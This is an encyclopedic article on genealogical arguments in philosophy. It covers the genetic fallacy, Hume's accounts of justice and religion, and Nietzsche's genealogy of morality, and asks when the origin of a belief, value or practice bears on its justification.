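# Vindicatory and Subversive Genealogy from Nietzsche to Bernard Williams

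## What a genealogy is and how an origin can bear on an idea

In philosophy, a genealogy is an account of how a belief, concept, value or practice arose, offered as relevant to what people should think of it now. The account may be purely historical, but it is often partly invented. A subversive genealogy (some writers say critical or debunking) gives people reason to be less confident in what it explains, or less attached to it. A vindicatory genealogy, a term from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, gives them reason to be more confident or attached, or shows that they can accept the explanation and remain confident.

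The word "genealogy" is most closely associated with Friedrich Nietzsche, whose *On the Genealogy of Morality* appeared in 1887, though David Hume was explaining beliefs and institutions by their origins a century and a half earlier. Edward Craig published a genealogy of the concept of knowledge in 1990, and Williams published one of truthfulness in 2002. Both accounts are favorable to what they explain. All these writers face the question of why an idea's origin should affect whether people ought to keep it.

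Xenophanes, a Greek poet and philosopher born in the sixth century BC, gave an early example of a subversive genealogy. He wrote that mortals suppose the gods are born, wear clothes and have human voices and bodies. But if cattle, horses or lions had hands and could paint, he argued, they would paint gods with bodies like their own. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reads the fragment as tracing Greek theology to a narcissistic wish to make gods in one's own image, rather than to reason or revelation.

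Most readers immediately feel the force of Xenophanes' story, which suggests that the Greeks would have pictured their gods in human form whatever the gods were like. The story challenges the grounds for the Greeks' belief but leaves open whether the belief is true. As Srinivasan points out, everything in the story could be true and the gods could still look like human beings, in which case the Greeks were right by luck.

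Srinivasan's examples of vindicatory genealogy are Thomas Hobbes's and John Locke's accounts of the origin of the state. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people living with no common power over them. Each fears the others and has reason to strike first, and nobody can count on keeping what he makes, so everyone has reason to agree to obey a sovereign. The story explains why there are states and also gives the reader a reason to want one. Locke told a similar story but arrived at a government with much narrower powers. This difference is a reason to look closely at what each author assumed about the starting condition.

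### The genetic fallacy

For much of the twentieth century, English-speaking analytic philosophers tended to think that arguments of both sorts rest on a mistake they called the genetic fallacy. Srinivasan credits the name to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, in their 1934 logic textbook, while Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, says the term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s.

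Cohen and Nagel described two mistakes. The first is to assume that what is logically simplest must have come first in time, as in early modern stories about what "primitive" man must have done when he invented language, religion or government. The second is to offer the history of a science or an institution as a substitute for an analysis of its structure. Srinivasan notes that the first charge is more awkward for vindicatory genealogies (Hobbes's and Locke's contracts are the kind of thing Cohen and Nagel had in mind), while the second is a problem for critical ones.

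The term's meaning has since changed. In the usual modern sense, people commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a thing true, false, good or bad from irrelevant facts about its origin. But Klement found that logic textbooks disagree about the fallacy's scope. Some apply the name to any evaluation of a belief by its causes, favourable or not, while others apply it only to attempts to discredit a belief. S. Morris Engel, in his textbook, defines the fallacy as condemning an idea's source in order to prove the idea false, and then explains that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability. If that explanation were right, it would be just as fallacious to praise the source in order to prove the idea true.

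The charge of fallacy relies on a distinction that the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) between the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification". He illustrated it with the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it to a public. Psychology, sociology and history can explain how the thinker reached the result, but logic and evidence determine whether it is justified. Richardson (2006) points out a further contrast in Reichenbach's text between discovery, which takes place within an individual scientist, and justification, which a community carries out in public.

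A common example is the chemist August Kekulé, who claimed to have discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* uses the case to argue that the dream is evidence neither for nor against the ring structure. Chemists had to test the hypothesis by other means.

Reichenbach wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin in 1933. Srinivasan, drawing on work by Ronald Giere, suggests that he wanted the distinction as an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. If a theory's standing does not depend on who thought of it, there can be no Jewish or Aryan science. Srinivasan adds that if Reichenbach was right, this fact about his motives has no philosophical interest.

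### When an origin is irrelevant

Some arguments from origins are fallacious, though not all. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), gives the example of someone who objects to smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The objection fails because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and people would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed.

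Klement's example applies to both unflattering and admirable facts about the person who holds a position. A politician takes up a position on gun control only because she learns from a study that voters will otherwise reject her. It does not follow that the position is wrong. Suppose instead that the position costs her campaign money and she holds it anyway. People may admire her courage, but it does not make the position right.

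In other cases, the cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward 2010) borrows an example from Larry Wright, in which a driver believes that the car needs servicing because it is making a clunking noise. The noise belongs to both the context of discovery and the context of justification. Reichenbach's distinction does not rule this out, because it only separates two questions.

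So the fallacy needs a narrower description. In *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, Queloz (2018) describes it as inferring something about justification from *irrelevant* information about origins. An inference from origins to justification is legitimate when some connection makes the origin relevant, and whoever draws it has to show what that connection is.

This makes the charge much less effective at ending an argument. As Queloz observes, the dispute is often about whether a fact about origins is relevant. In *The Future of an Illusion*, which Ward discusses, Sigmund Freud traced the belief that good is finally rewarded and evil punished, in this life or a later one, to a need to make human helplessness tolerable. He concluded that people are not justified in holding it. A critic who answers "genetic fallacy" has stated a disagreement but not yet argued for it. Freud's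 explanation does seem relevant to a believer whose only basis for the belief is a wish. It does much less to undermine the belief of someone who has an independent argument for an afterlife, and that argument would need a separate answer.

### What a genealogy can be about, and what it can conclude

Much of the confusion about genealogy comes from treating all its targets, and all its conclusions, as the same kind of thing. Srinivasan names three separate targets, each with its own worry: whether beliefs are true, whether values are really valuable, and whether concepts fit the world. Practices, such as voting or promising, are a fourth target.

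Ratcliffe's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Out of the Fly-Bottle* (2025), classifies genealogies by whether they undermine or legitimate their object, and by whether that object is a belief or the "background framework" of concepts and standards within which people form beliefs. Genealogies of beliefs are debunking if they undermine and vindicatory if they legitimate. The corresponding genealogies of frameworks are problematising and rationalising.

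The map is useful, but "legitimating" covers too much. Ratcliffe says that vindicatory genealogies typically legitimate a belief by revealing a need that it serves. But a false belief can also serve a need. For example, a patient's unfounded confidence of recovery may help him through an operation. Showing that a belief is useful shows something about holding it, but not whether it is true. Ratcliffe does note that Williams's defence of truthfulness depends on what truthfulness does for people. A finer map separates conclusions about a belief's usefulness from conclusions about its truth.

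| Verdict | What it can apply to | What the genealogist has to show |
|---|---|---|
| False | Factual beliefs | The belief came from something that makes it false, or from a process that usually yields falsehoods |
| Unsupported | Factual beliefs, including beliefs about where a practice gets its authority | The supposed grounds for the belief do not support it |
| Harmful | Beliefs, concepts, values, practices | Living with it damages people, or some people, now |
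| Useful | Beliefs, concepts, values, practices | It meets a need that people still have |
| Worthy of respect | Chiefly values and practices | People can know how it arose and still stand by it |

"False" is the hardest of these to establish from an origin. Ratcliffe imagines someone who believes that a plane is flying overhead and then learns that his coffee contained a large dose of a hallucinogen. He has lost his reason for the belief, but there may well be a plane. To show that a belief is false, the genealogist needs a stranger case, such as Klement's, in which mirrors make a cat lying under a mat look as if it were on top. There, the fact that makes the belief false also produces it. Such cases are rare, so a genealogist who attacks a factual belief will nearly always have to settle for showing that it is unsupported, which is undercutting, as distinct from refutation. Whether an origin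 supports or undercuts a belief depends on whether the way people came by it was truth-tracking, that is, more likely to produce the belief if it is true than if it is false.

Concepts and practices cannot be false, and on Queloz's view neither can values. Nobody can refute the concept of a weekend, but people can ask whether it serves them well. A genealogist may help to answer by showing what need the concept arose to meet, a method Queloz calls pragmatic genealogy. Whether values can be false is disputed. "Cruelty is wrong" looks like a belief, and philosophers who hold that there are moral facts will say that it is a true one. Those who use evolution to cast doubt on such facts also treat moral judgements as beliefs, but argue that they are unsupported. Classifying honesty as a value or as the belief that lying is wrong can therefore decide in advance which verdicts are possible.

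Queloz holds that concepts, values and practices are neither true nor false, so he allows that a genealogy of one of them may neither support nor undermine it. He calls a practice "rationally contingent" to the extent that the best explanation of why a group engages in it gives no reason to prefer it to its alternatives, including giving it up. For example, the history of why a country drives on the left might give its inhabitants no reason to think left is better than right and no reason to switch.

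Queloz insists that this result need not unsettle anyone. Beliefs aim at truth, so people have reason to doubt a belief with nothing in its favour, but they do not adopt concepts and customs on the condition that these are better than every possible alternative. Still, by showing people that others have lived differently, such histories may lead them to stop treating a custom as inevitable and start treating it as something they can choose. Queloz, following Elizabeth Anderson, describes this as turning dogmas into tools.

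### Practices that rest on their own origin

In some cases, no philosophical theory is needed to link origin and justification, because the people concerned already link them. Catholics hold that today's clergy have their spiritual authority by apostolic succession, passed down from the Apostles through an unbroken line of popes and bishops. Citizens of a democracy treat a decision as binding because it was reached by a democratic procedure. Many rituals continue because a revered founder performed them that way. Queloz calls these "genetically justified practices". Checking whether the authority is real requires looking into the past, and it would be absurd to accuse a historian of the genetic fallacy for doing so.

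Queloz sets out the vindicatory argument in a form that comes, slightly reworded, to this:

1. The authority of practice P rests on a certain account of how P came about.
2. Inquiry into how P came about suggests that this account is true.
3. Therefore P has, to that extent, the authority that people claim for it.

The subversive argument has the same first premise. Its second premise is that inquiry suggests the account is false, and the conclusion is that P lacks, to that extent, the authority people claim for it. If a historian found that officials had invented the count in a referendum, the result would lose its authority over the citizens, even if the policy were sensible.

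The words "to that extent" limit both what a confirmed origin can establish and what a discredited one can undermine. A perfect record of ordinations back to the first century would confirm the historical part of the Catholic claim, but it would not show that the Apostles had spiritual authority or that laying on hands can pass it along. Similarly, an honest count shows that the voters chose a policy, but not that they chose well. A practice that loses the authority it drew from its origin may also have other merits. For example, a congregation that learned its founder was a legend could still have reason to go on meeting.

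Queloz expects inquiries of this kind to end in one of two verdicts, since an account of the past is either true or false. He adds that finding no evidence for the account is already some evidence against it. This seems too general. A lack of evidence counts against an account when we would expect the evidence to have survived, as with last year's ballot papers, but hardly at all when most of the records would have perished anyway, as with the appointment of a bishop in the second century. In the second kind of case, we may have to conclude that nobody knows whether the account is true.

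Whether a practice belongs in this class depends on how people now defend it, which can be hard to determine. Some defenders of liberalism present it as the outcome of reason's progress through history, and Queloz points out that a history showing it came about in some other way would count against that claim. Such a history would not undermine the position of liberals who never made the claim.

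## Hume and the early Nietzsche: supportive and critical origin stories, 1739 to 1878

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote an origin story that supports justice, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and one that undermines religion, in 1757. He gives both unflattering origins, tracing justice to greed and family favouritism, and religion mostly to fear. In 1878, nine years before the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche published an account of justice much like Hume's, though it is harder to say whether his version supports justice.

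### Hume on justice and property

Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean respect for property. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he starts from human weakness. A lion is strong enough to satisfy its appetite and a sheep needs only grass, but human beings need food, clothing and shelter that they can hardly get alone. In society they can join forces, divide their labour and help each other through misfortune. Nobody living alone could have worked out these advantages beforehand, so Hume supposes that sexual attraction and care for children first bring people together, and that children learn the value of cooperation by growing up in families.

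Larger groups are unstable for two reasons. First, people's generosity is limited. Hume thinks philosophers have exaggerated human selfishness, and points out that most heads of households spend most of their money on their wives and children. But if everyone favours his own family, families will clash much as selfish individuals would. Second, possessions keep their value when they change hands, and there are never enough of them to satisfy everyone. By contrast, nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and a man who injures someone's body does not acquire its strength.

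Natural moral feeling cannot solve the problem, because it is partial too: people blame a man who puts a stranger's interests before his own children's. The solution is a convention that people leave one another in possession of what they have acquired. Hume denies that this is a promise, since promising itself depends on conventions. He compares it to two men rowing a boat, who keep time without having promised to. Each person sees that he will do better by leaving others' goods alone if they leave his alone, and experience gradually makes everyone more confident that the rest will comply. Benevolence towards strangers is too weak to restrain greed, so greed itself must do so, and it can because people acquire far more in a peaceful society than in a free-for-all. People have the ideas of justice, property, right and obligation only once the convention exists.

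This explains why people would follow the rules, but not why they think it virtuous to do so, which Hume treats as a separate question. In a small group, he says, self-interest is enough to make people follow the rules. In a tribe or nation, people more easily lose sight of the harm each breach does, and they are tempted to cheat. But they still notice when others wrong them, and through sympathy they share the uneasiness of victims they have never met. They come to disapprove of injustice in general and extend the disapproval to their own conduct. Parents and politicians strengthen the feeling, but Hume denies that politicians could have invented it, because words like "honourable" would have meant nothing to people with no moral feelings of their own.

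Hume calls the state of nature a "mere philosophical fiction". He argues that human beings must have been social from the start, because even a parent who wants peace among his children has to make rules about who keeps what. He defends using the fiction by comparing it to physics, where people treat a single motion as if it were made up of two. Cohen and Nagel's complaint about writers who mistake the logically simplest condition for the earliest one therefore has little force against him.

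### Why the story supports justice

Hume returned to the subject in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he considers the objection that property is a kind of superstition. People who mock religious food laws point out that a fowl is the same bird on Thursday, when the believer may eat it, as on Friday, when he may not. Property rules can seem just as arbitrary. A man may eat the fruit of one tree but commits a crime if he touches the fruit of another ten paces away. A coat becomes his when its owner pronounces a few words. Hume agrees that, apart from the interests of society, respect for property would be as groundless as the crudest superstition. But he argues that society could not exist without justice, whereas superstition is useless and burdensome.

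Hume concludes that his account strengthens the obligation to be just, since a duty can have no better foundation than human society's dependence on it. The low motive in his account, self-interest, does not undermine the obligation. The interest that led people to adopt the rules of justice is also a reason to keep them, and Hume's readers still have that interest. Similarly, the clunking of a driver's car both causes and justifies his belief that it needs a service.

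This support has limits, most of which Hume states himself. If nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone cared about strangers as much as about himself, justice would be useless. People already do without property in air and water, and close friends often share what they own. Moreover, the story supports the system of rules as a whole, but not necessarily every act the rules require. Hume admits that when a good man returns a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", the public is worse off. Someone who could profit by breaking a rule, without being caught or weakening the system, seems to have no self-interested reason to obey it. Hume later attributed this reasoning to a "sensible knave", and conceded that a man who feels no reluctance to cheat will be hard to persuade.

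A more troubling limit concerns people without power. Hume imagines rational creatures living among human beings but too weak to resist or to make their resentment felt. He says humans should treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice, because justice would not benefit the humans. He then remarks that Europeans' great superiority over the "Indians" tempted the Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to them, and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". His wording suggests that he thought the Europeans were wrong. But on his theory, their only error about justice can have been to overestimate their own superiority. Most people now would say that the Europeans owed the Indians justice however weak the Indians were, and Hume's story doesn't support that belief.

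### Hume on religion

Hume begins the *Natural History of Religion* (1757) by separating the question of religion's foundation in reason from the question of its origin in human nature. He professes to have no doubts about the first, since the whole of nature points to an intelligent author. The rest of the work is about the second. Hume argues that religion cannot come from an instinct like parental love, because some nations reportedly have no religion and those that do disagree about almost everything. He concludes that it must come from something less fixed in human nature.

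In *Origin of Polytheism*, Hume reasons from the content of early religion to its cause. Studying nature would have led people to believe in one god, because nature looks like the product of a single plan, whereas thinking about their own fortunes would have led them to believe in many. The sun ripens crops that a storm then ruins, and a nation winning a war may be starving after bad weather, which suggests several gods working against each other. Since Hume thinks the earliest religions were polytheistic, he infers that they came from people's hopes and, especially, fears about the events of life.

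The rest of the explanation is psychological. Hume says that people don't know what causes sickness and famine or how to prevent them, and cannot stop thinking about these unknown causes. They also tend to see everything as similar to themselves, finding faces in the moon and armies in the clouds. So they imagine the unknown causes as persons, whom they can then try to please. Gamblers and sailors, whose lives depend most on chance, are the most superstitious. Monotheism develops when worshippers compete to flatter a favourite god, adding one title after another until they call him infinite. At that point, Hume says, they "coincide, by chance, with the principles of reason and true philosophy".

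Like Xenophanes' story, Hume's undercuts the belief without refuting it, and somebody else could still have a good argument for a creator. Many readers doubt that Hume thought there was one. In his posthumous *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, one character attacks at length the design argument, which infers a creator from nature's order. Without this separate argument about evidence, Hume's origin story would not threaten the theism of a philosopher who relies on the design argument.

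Hume's history is also open to challenge. His evidence comes largely from ancient authors and travellers, and he assumes that the peoples he calls uninstructed preserve the earliest form of religion. Even if he was wrong about the first religions, part of his criticism would stand, because he also describes believers of his own day, and the accuracy of that description does not depend on what happened in prehistory. Hume says that an ordinary European, asked why he believes in a creator, will mention a sudden death or a drought and never the order of nature.

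### Why one story supports and the other undermines

The stories about property and religion both start from unflattering causes, so such causes cannot be what makes a story critical. More depends on whether the thing being explained involves a claim about what already exists. People who set up a system of property are not describing anything that existed beforehand, so Hume does not undermine the system by showing that they set it up for their own benefit. Religious believers do claim that a god already exists, and fear of famine gives them a reason to want a powerful protector but no evidence that there is one.

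Hume separately criticizes superstition as useless, and he thinks that popular religion also makes people behave worse. A believer who repays a loan feels that he has done nothing for his god, because he owed the money anyway. Fasting or whipping himself seems more purely religious to him, because it does no good and he has no other motive for it. If Hume were wrong and religion made people kinder, that would be a reason to encourage it but not evidence that gods exist.

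Hume's account of justice also undermines one belief about it. Some of his contemporaries held that the rules of justice follow from eternal relations that reason discovers, as it discovers truths of geometry. Hume replies that the rules would disappear if goods were plentiful or people were kind to everyone, even though no such relation would have changed. A reader who accepts his account therefore has more reason to respect property, but less reason to believe that property rights exist independently of human circumstances.

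### Nietzsche's account of justice

Nietzsche gives his version in section 92 of *Human, All Too Human* (1878). Queloz (2017), in *Nietzsche's Pragmatic Genealogy of Justice*, quotes the section in full and remarks in passing that Hume's account strikingly resembles it. Nietzsche says that justice begins between parties of roughly equal power. Their interests conflict, but a fight would hurt both and might settle nothing, so they negotiate. Each gives up something for something he values more. Justice is therefore originally a form of exchange, and Nietzsche includes gratitude and revenge under the same heading, since both repay what somebody has done. The parties act from self-preservation and are clear-headed enough to see that fighting would be a waste.

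Nietzsche takes the point about equality from the Greek historian Thucydides. When Athens set out to conquer the small island of Melos, its envoys told the Melians to submit or be destroyed, and refused to discuss whether this was just. They said that questions of justice arise only between those with equal power to enforce it. Hume reached the same limit with his imaginary weak creatures. In a sequel, Nietzsche adds that equality is less rare than it sounds, because weak people band together until they can match a dangerous neighbour.

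The second half of the section explains how justice came to look unselfish. People forgot the original purpose of just actions, and for thousands of years adults trained children to admire and imitate such actions. People valued just actions highly because they seemed unselfish, and the value kept growing because people prize what others have worked and made sacrifices for. Nietzsche ends by remarking that the world would look much less moral without forgetfulness.

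Queloz reads Nietzsche's account of justice as an early pragmatic genealogy, in which justice meets the need to settle conflicts without a ruinous fight. He thinks Nietzsche was modelling a recurring situation and had no particular period in mind. That would explain why Nietzsche, a trained classical scholar, offered so little history. The one event he mentions, at Melos, is a case where justice failed to arise. Nietzsche uses the model to answer a doubt about whether something as lofty as justice could have a natural origin, so he needs to show only that it *could* have developed from motives everyone already recognises. Queloz also argues that because conflicts between well-matched rivals are so common, people would probably have arrived at something like justice even if history had gone very differently.

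Queloz also claims that the more general a model's starting conditions are, the more likely it is to describe what really happened. But Hume's model is about as general as Nietzsche's and starts from different conditions, namely scarce goods and the rules a parent sets for children, who are not the parent's equals. Both models could be partly right, and their generality doesn't help us decide how much the process each describes contributed.

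Whether Nietzsche's story supports justice depends on what he thought would happen if people remembered its selfish origin. On one reading, they are attached to justice only because they have forgotten its origin, and the story threatens that attachment by reminding them. Queloz prefers a second reading, on which people had to forget the origin to develop the concept, but the concept no longer depends on their forgetting. Once people stopped thinking of justice as a bargain, they could value it for its own sake and apply it to people too weak to bargain. This would supply what was missing from Hume's account of the powerless, at least as an explanation of how people came to think that the weak are owed justice. In his *Précis* (2024), Queloz calls such practices self-effacingly functional, meaning that they serve their function only if people have other motives for maintaining them.

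Some of what Nietzsche wrote fits the first reading better. He says that the high value of justice depends on the *appearance* that just actions are unegoistic, which suggests that the appearance is false. Queloz can reply that it became true once people came to act for the sake of justice. But the motives that Nietzsche says later replaced usefulness include fear, habit and vanity as well as benevolence, and only benevolence is clearly unselfish. Section 20 of the same book supports Queloz better. There Nietzsche says that a thinker who has freed himself from metaphysics must go back and grasp the historical justification of the ideas he has left behind, or lose the best that mankind has produced.

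### Paul Rée and the "English" genealogists

In *The Origin of the Moral Sensations* (1877), Nietzsche's friend Paul Rée, a German philosopher, had already used the idea that people forgot why they first valued something. On Rée's account, people first praised unselfish actions because these were useful to the community. Later generations, who grew up hearing the praise, forgot the reason and called such actions good in themselves. Nietzsche recalls in the preface to the *Genealogy* that he began *Human, All Too Human* during a winter in Sorrento, where Rée was staying with him.

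In the preface to *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche grouped Rée with "all English genealogists of morality", a label for a style of explanation, since Rée was not English. He complains that they treat altruistic valuation as if it were moral valuation itself. He lists earlier passages for comparison, including section 92 of *Human, All Too Human*, which starts from a bargain between rivals and involves no kindness. Section 45 of the same book differs from Rée even more plainly. There Nietzsche writes that among ruling tribes and castes, a "good" man was one with the power to repay good with good and evil with evil.

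So Nietzsche already disagreed with Rée in 1878 about what people had first valued. But he showed little sign of objecting to Rée's way of explaining morality, and *Human, All Too Human* praises Rée as one of the boldest thinkers. By 1887 he did object, calling it psychologically absurd to suppose that people forgot the usefulness of actions whose usefulness they experienced all the time. As Queloz acknowledges, this also seems to count against section 92. Queloz answers that the later Nietzsche refined the early method, replacing forgotten purposes with purposes of which people were never conscious, and that the 1887 preface still refers readers to section 92. But the preface cites that section for the claim that justice began as a settlement between equals, which does not depend on forgetting. The objection is weaker against Hume, who thought that habit stops people from noticing why justice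 is useful, but that they remember easily whenever somebody asks what would happen if everyone stole.

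## Nietzsche's Genealogy of Morality: the worth of values, not their falsity

Nietzsche did not regard his dispute with Rée as very important. In the preface to the *Genealogy* he says that hypotheses about the origin of morality, his own or anyone else's, mattered to him only as one means among many of finding out what morality is worth.

In section 3 of the preface, Nietzsche separates the question of what moral values are worth from the question of where they came from. He recalls that at thirteen he wondered where evil came from and decided that God was its father. Later he asked under what conditions people had invented the judgements "good" and "evil", and then what value those judgements have, and whether they have helped or hindered human flourishing. Section 6 connects the two questions. People have taken for granted that the good man does more for humanity than the evil one. Nietzsche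 suspects that the opposite may be true, and that the morality of compassion makes life comfortable now at the expense of what human beings could become. He says that finding out requires a critique of moral values, and that the critic needs to know how those values arose and changed. He came to call this project revaluation. The book's three essays contain the history.

### Good and evil

In the first essay, Nietzsche replies to Rée that the first people to use the word "good" were nobles describing themselves, not people who had benefited from kindness. "Good" meant well-born, powerful and truthful, and "bad" was an afterthought that meant common. His evidence is mostly etymological. For example, the German *schlecht* (bad) was originally the same word as *schlicht* (plain), and he says it once referred to ordinary people without insulting them.

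Nietzsche traces the change from "good and bad" to "good and evil" to a rivalry between warriors and priests. The priests are physically weaker, and because they cannot strike back, their hatred grows. Nietzsche calls this *ressentiment* (French for "resentment"), a grudge that people cannot act on and so satisfy in imagination. The priests take revenge by reversing the standard of value. They call the warriors' strength and pride evil, and then call good whatever is least like a warrior. Poor and powerless people have good reason to agree, because the new standard turns their circumstances into virtues, treating their inability to retaliate as forgiveness and their submission as obedience to God. In *The value of our values*, Prescott-Couch sums up the story as one of "archaic status competition".

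The reversal also depends on a belief in free will. Nietzsche imagines lambs who call birds of prey evil. To blame the birds, the lambs must think that a bird of prey could choose to be a lamb, and to take credit for their own gentleness, they must think they chose it. Nietzsche argues separately against this belief. He says that people talk of lightning flashing as if the lightning were one thing and the flash something it does. In the same way, they imagine a neutral person behind the strong man's actions who could have chosen not to act.

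Nietzsche claims that the Jews began this "slaves' revolt in morality" and that Christians inherited it. He writes about it with both admiration and loathing, in language that anti-Semites later found useful, though he despised anti-Semites and lists them in the second essay among the people in whom *ressentiment* now thrives. As evidence that the motive was revenge, he quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that the blessed in heaven will see the damned suffer and so enjoy their own bliss more. He also quotes at length Tertullian, a Christian writer of about 200 AD, who looks forward to watching governors and philosophers burn. These passages show that some Christians enjoyed imagining revenge, but not that a wish for revenge produced Christian values, which may also have appealed to people who wanted protection or company.

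Nietzsche objected to Rée that people could not have forgotten why they valued unselfishness, but Millgram (2007), in *Who Was Nietzsche's Genealogist?*, points out that Nietzsche's own account also requires people to forget a lot. If the weak invented hell to console themselves, they had to forget inventing it before it could console them. The masters had to forget that they considered the people warning them about hell resentful liars. Brian Leiter has answered that the weak may have invented hell unconsciously and so had nothing to forget. This helps explain why the weak believed in hell, but it doesn't explain why the masters did.

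### Guilt and bad conscience

The second essay begins with the ability to make promises, which requires people to remember tomorrow what they undertook today. Nietzsche thinks that human beings are naturally and healthily forgetful, and that early societies overcame this with pain. He lists old German punishments, including stoning, breaking on the wheel and boiling in oil, and says they taught people to remember five or six prohibitions. Millgram reports the objection that a creature without memory could not learn from pain either. Nietzsche's account avoids this problem if early people had poor memories rather than none.

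Nietzsche derives *Schuld* (guilt) from *Schulden* (debts). A debtor who could not pay had to offer something else, and Nietzsche claims that creditors accepted his pain because people enjoy making others suffer. The Twelve Tables, an early Roman law code, allowed creditors to cut up a debtor's body, with no penalty for taking too much or too little. Communities came to treat their members as debtors too. A lawbreaker had enjoyed peace and protection but failed to keep his side of the bargain, so the community punished him.

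Nietzsche thinks punishment makes people harder and more cautious, and he denies that it taught them to feel guilty. The criminal sees the authorities spy, deceive and kill with a good conscience, so he cannot think that such acts are wrong in themselves, and he regards his punishment as bad luck.

In Nietzsche's account, bad conscience began when conquerors forced a roaming population to live in a state. The conquered people still had their aggressive instincts but could no longer direct them at others, so they turned these instincts on themselves. He calls this internalization and thinks it gave human beings their inner life.

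Religion then connected this self-torment with debt. Tribes believed that they owed their existence to their ancestors and repaid them with sacrifices. As a tribe became more powerful, it imagined a more powerful ancestor and a larger debt, until the ancestor became a god. People who already wanted to hurt themselves seized on the idea that they owed the Christian God, the greatest creditor of all, a debt they could never repay. Christians then taught that God had sacrificed himself to pay it.

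Nietzsche does not think this ugly history is enough to condemn conscience. He calls bad conscience an illness in the way that pregnancy is one, and he credits it with producing ideals and perhaps beauty itself. He also finds "blood and horror" at the basis of all good things, including reason and self-control. If a cruel origin were enough to condemn something, he would have to condemn reason too.

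### The ascetic ideal

The third essay is about the ascetic ideal, which praises poverty, humility and chastity and treats the denial of bodily and worldly desires as the best way to live. Nietzsche asks why living creatures would adopt an ideal so hostile to life. He answers that philosophers like solitude and chastity because these leave them free to think, while priests gain power from the ideal.

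His main explanation concerns people who are sick or unhappy and want somebody to blame. The priest agrees that somebody is to blame, but tells them that they themselves are. This stops them from attacking one another and gives their suffering a meaning, as punishment for sin. Nietzsche thinks this treatment made them sicker by adding guilt to their pain, but also kept them alive. He argues that people would rather want nothingness than not want anything, and that they can endure suffering if they see a reason for it.

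The ascetic ideal can survive the loss of religious belief. Christianity trained people to examine their consciences honestly. That habit developed into the scientist's demand for honesty about everything, which eventually made belief in God impossible. Atheist scholars still hold the ideal, though they may think they have escaped it, because they assume that truth is worth any sacrifice. Millgram describes their devotion to truth as the ideal's most refined form. Nietzsche therefore asks what this will to truth is worth.

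Nietzsche remains committed to truthfulness after discovering its ascetic origins. He opens the first essay by hoping that historians of morality have learned to prefer the truth, however ugly, to what they wish were true. He sees a danger of nihilism, the conclusion that nothing has value. People may reach it if they are too honest to believe in a higher world but still think that only a higher world could make anything valuable.

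### Why a bad origin does not settle a value's worth

In section 345 of *The Gay Science*, which he added in 1887, the year of the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche makes the general point that even if a morality grew out of an error, discovering this would not touch the problem of its value. He criticises historians who expose a people's foolish opinions about its morality and then suppose that they have criticised the morality itself. A drug's value to a sick man, he says, likewise does not depend on whether the man thinks about medicine scientifically or like an old woman.

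*Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking* (Queloz and Cueni 2019) collects three notebook entries that make much the same point. In 1884 (26[161] in the standard numbering), Nietzsche writes that moral valuations may have thoroughly unflattering origins, but that they now exist as forces and have their value as forces. He compares them to a regime that began in deceit and violence and is valuable because it rules. In 1885 (2[189]), he says that inquiring into the origin of our valuations is not the same as criticising them.

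In another entry from 1885 (2[131]), Nietzsche explains that people confuse the two because they assume that a thing with an immoral origin is worth little. This assumption is itself a moral judgement. A critic who attacks Christian morality because it began in hatred therefore relies on a moral view, perhaps a Christian one, that hatred contaminates whatever comes from it. Queloz and Cueni regard this assumption as a main target of the *Genealogy*. Notebook entries are weaker evidence of Nietzsche's views than what he published, but here they agree with section 345.

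The 1884 entry also allows an exception. If people's attachment to their values depends on a belief about where those values came from, it will weaken when they learn that the belief is false. In *Twilight of the Idols*, written in 1888, Nietzsche treats Christian morality as such a case. He says that it is a command from God and stands or falls with belief in God, and he mocks the English novelist George Eliot for giving up the belief but keeping the morality. Christian morality would then resemble the authority of Catholic clergy, which depends on a claim about its own past.

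But losing belief in God removes only the authority that morality had as God's command. Eliot could reply that she values kindness for what it does for people, which is the kind of reason Nietzsche thinks relevant. Still, if a morality restrains people only while they believe God commanded it, learning that he did not may leave it with no good effects, even though this discovery is no reason to think those effects were bad.

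### Why belief in God is different

Six years before the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche seemed to claim much more for origins. In the heading of section 95 of *Daybreak* (1881), he calls historical refutation the definitive kind. He writes that people used to try to prove that there is no God, but now they show how belief in God could have arisen and how it became so important, which makes a disproof superfluous. Earlier atheists could refute every existing argument for God and still worry that somebody would find a better one.

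"Refutation" is too strong a word for this, because showing that nobody needs a disproof is not the same as giving one. To get from the history to atheism, Nietzsche needs three further assumptions:

1. People would have come to believe in God in this way whether or not he existed.
2. There is no good independent evidence that he exists.
3. People should not believe that something exists without good evidence for it.

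A theologian with a new argument for God would reject the second, so the history, like Hume's, only undercuts the belief. At most, it also makes people less inclined to look for better proofs. Nietzsche comes close to saying this in section 9 of *Human, All Too Human*. He admits that a metaphysical world might exist, but says that only passion, error and self-deception have led people to believe in one. He thinks that exposing these methods refutes the systems built on them, though it leaves open the possibility of a metaphysical world, which nobody can do anything with.

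Nietzsche mostly treats factual beliefs and values differently. A belief in God is supposed to fit the facts, so people lose a reason for holding it when they learn that they would have held it regardless of the facts. With a value, he asks how it affects the people who live by it, and they could have adopted a helpful value for a bad reason. *Daybreak* is earlier than the passages about values, so he may also have changed his mind, but the difference in subject is enough to reconcile the texts. By 1888 he had an objection to the Christian God that did not depend on evidence. In *The Antichrist* he says that if somebody proved this God's existence, he would be even less able to believe in him, because he thinks what Christians worship is contemptible.

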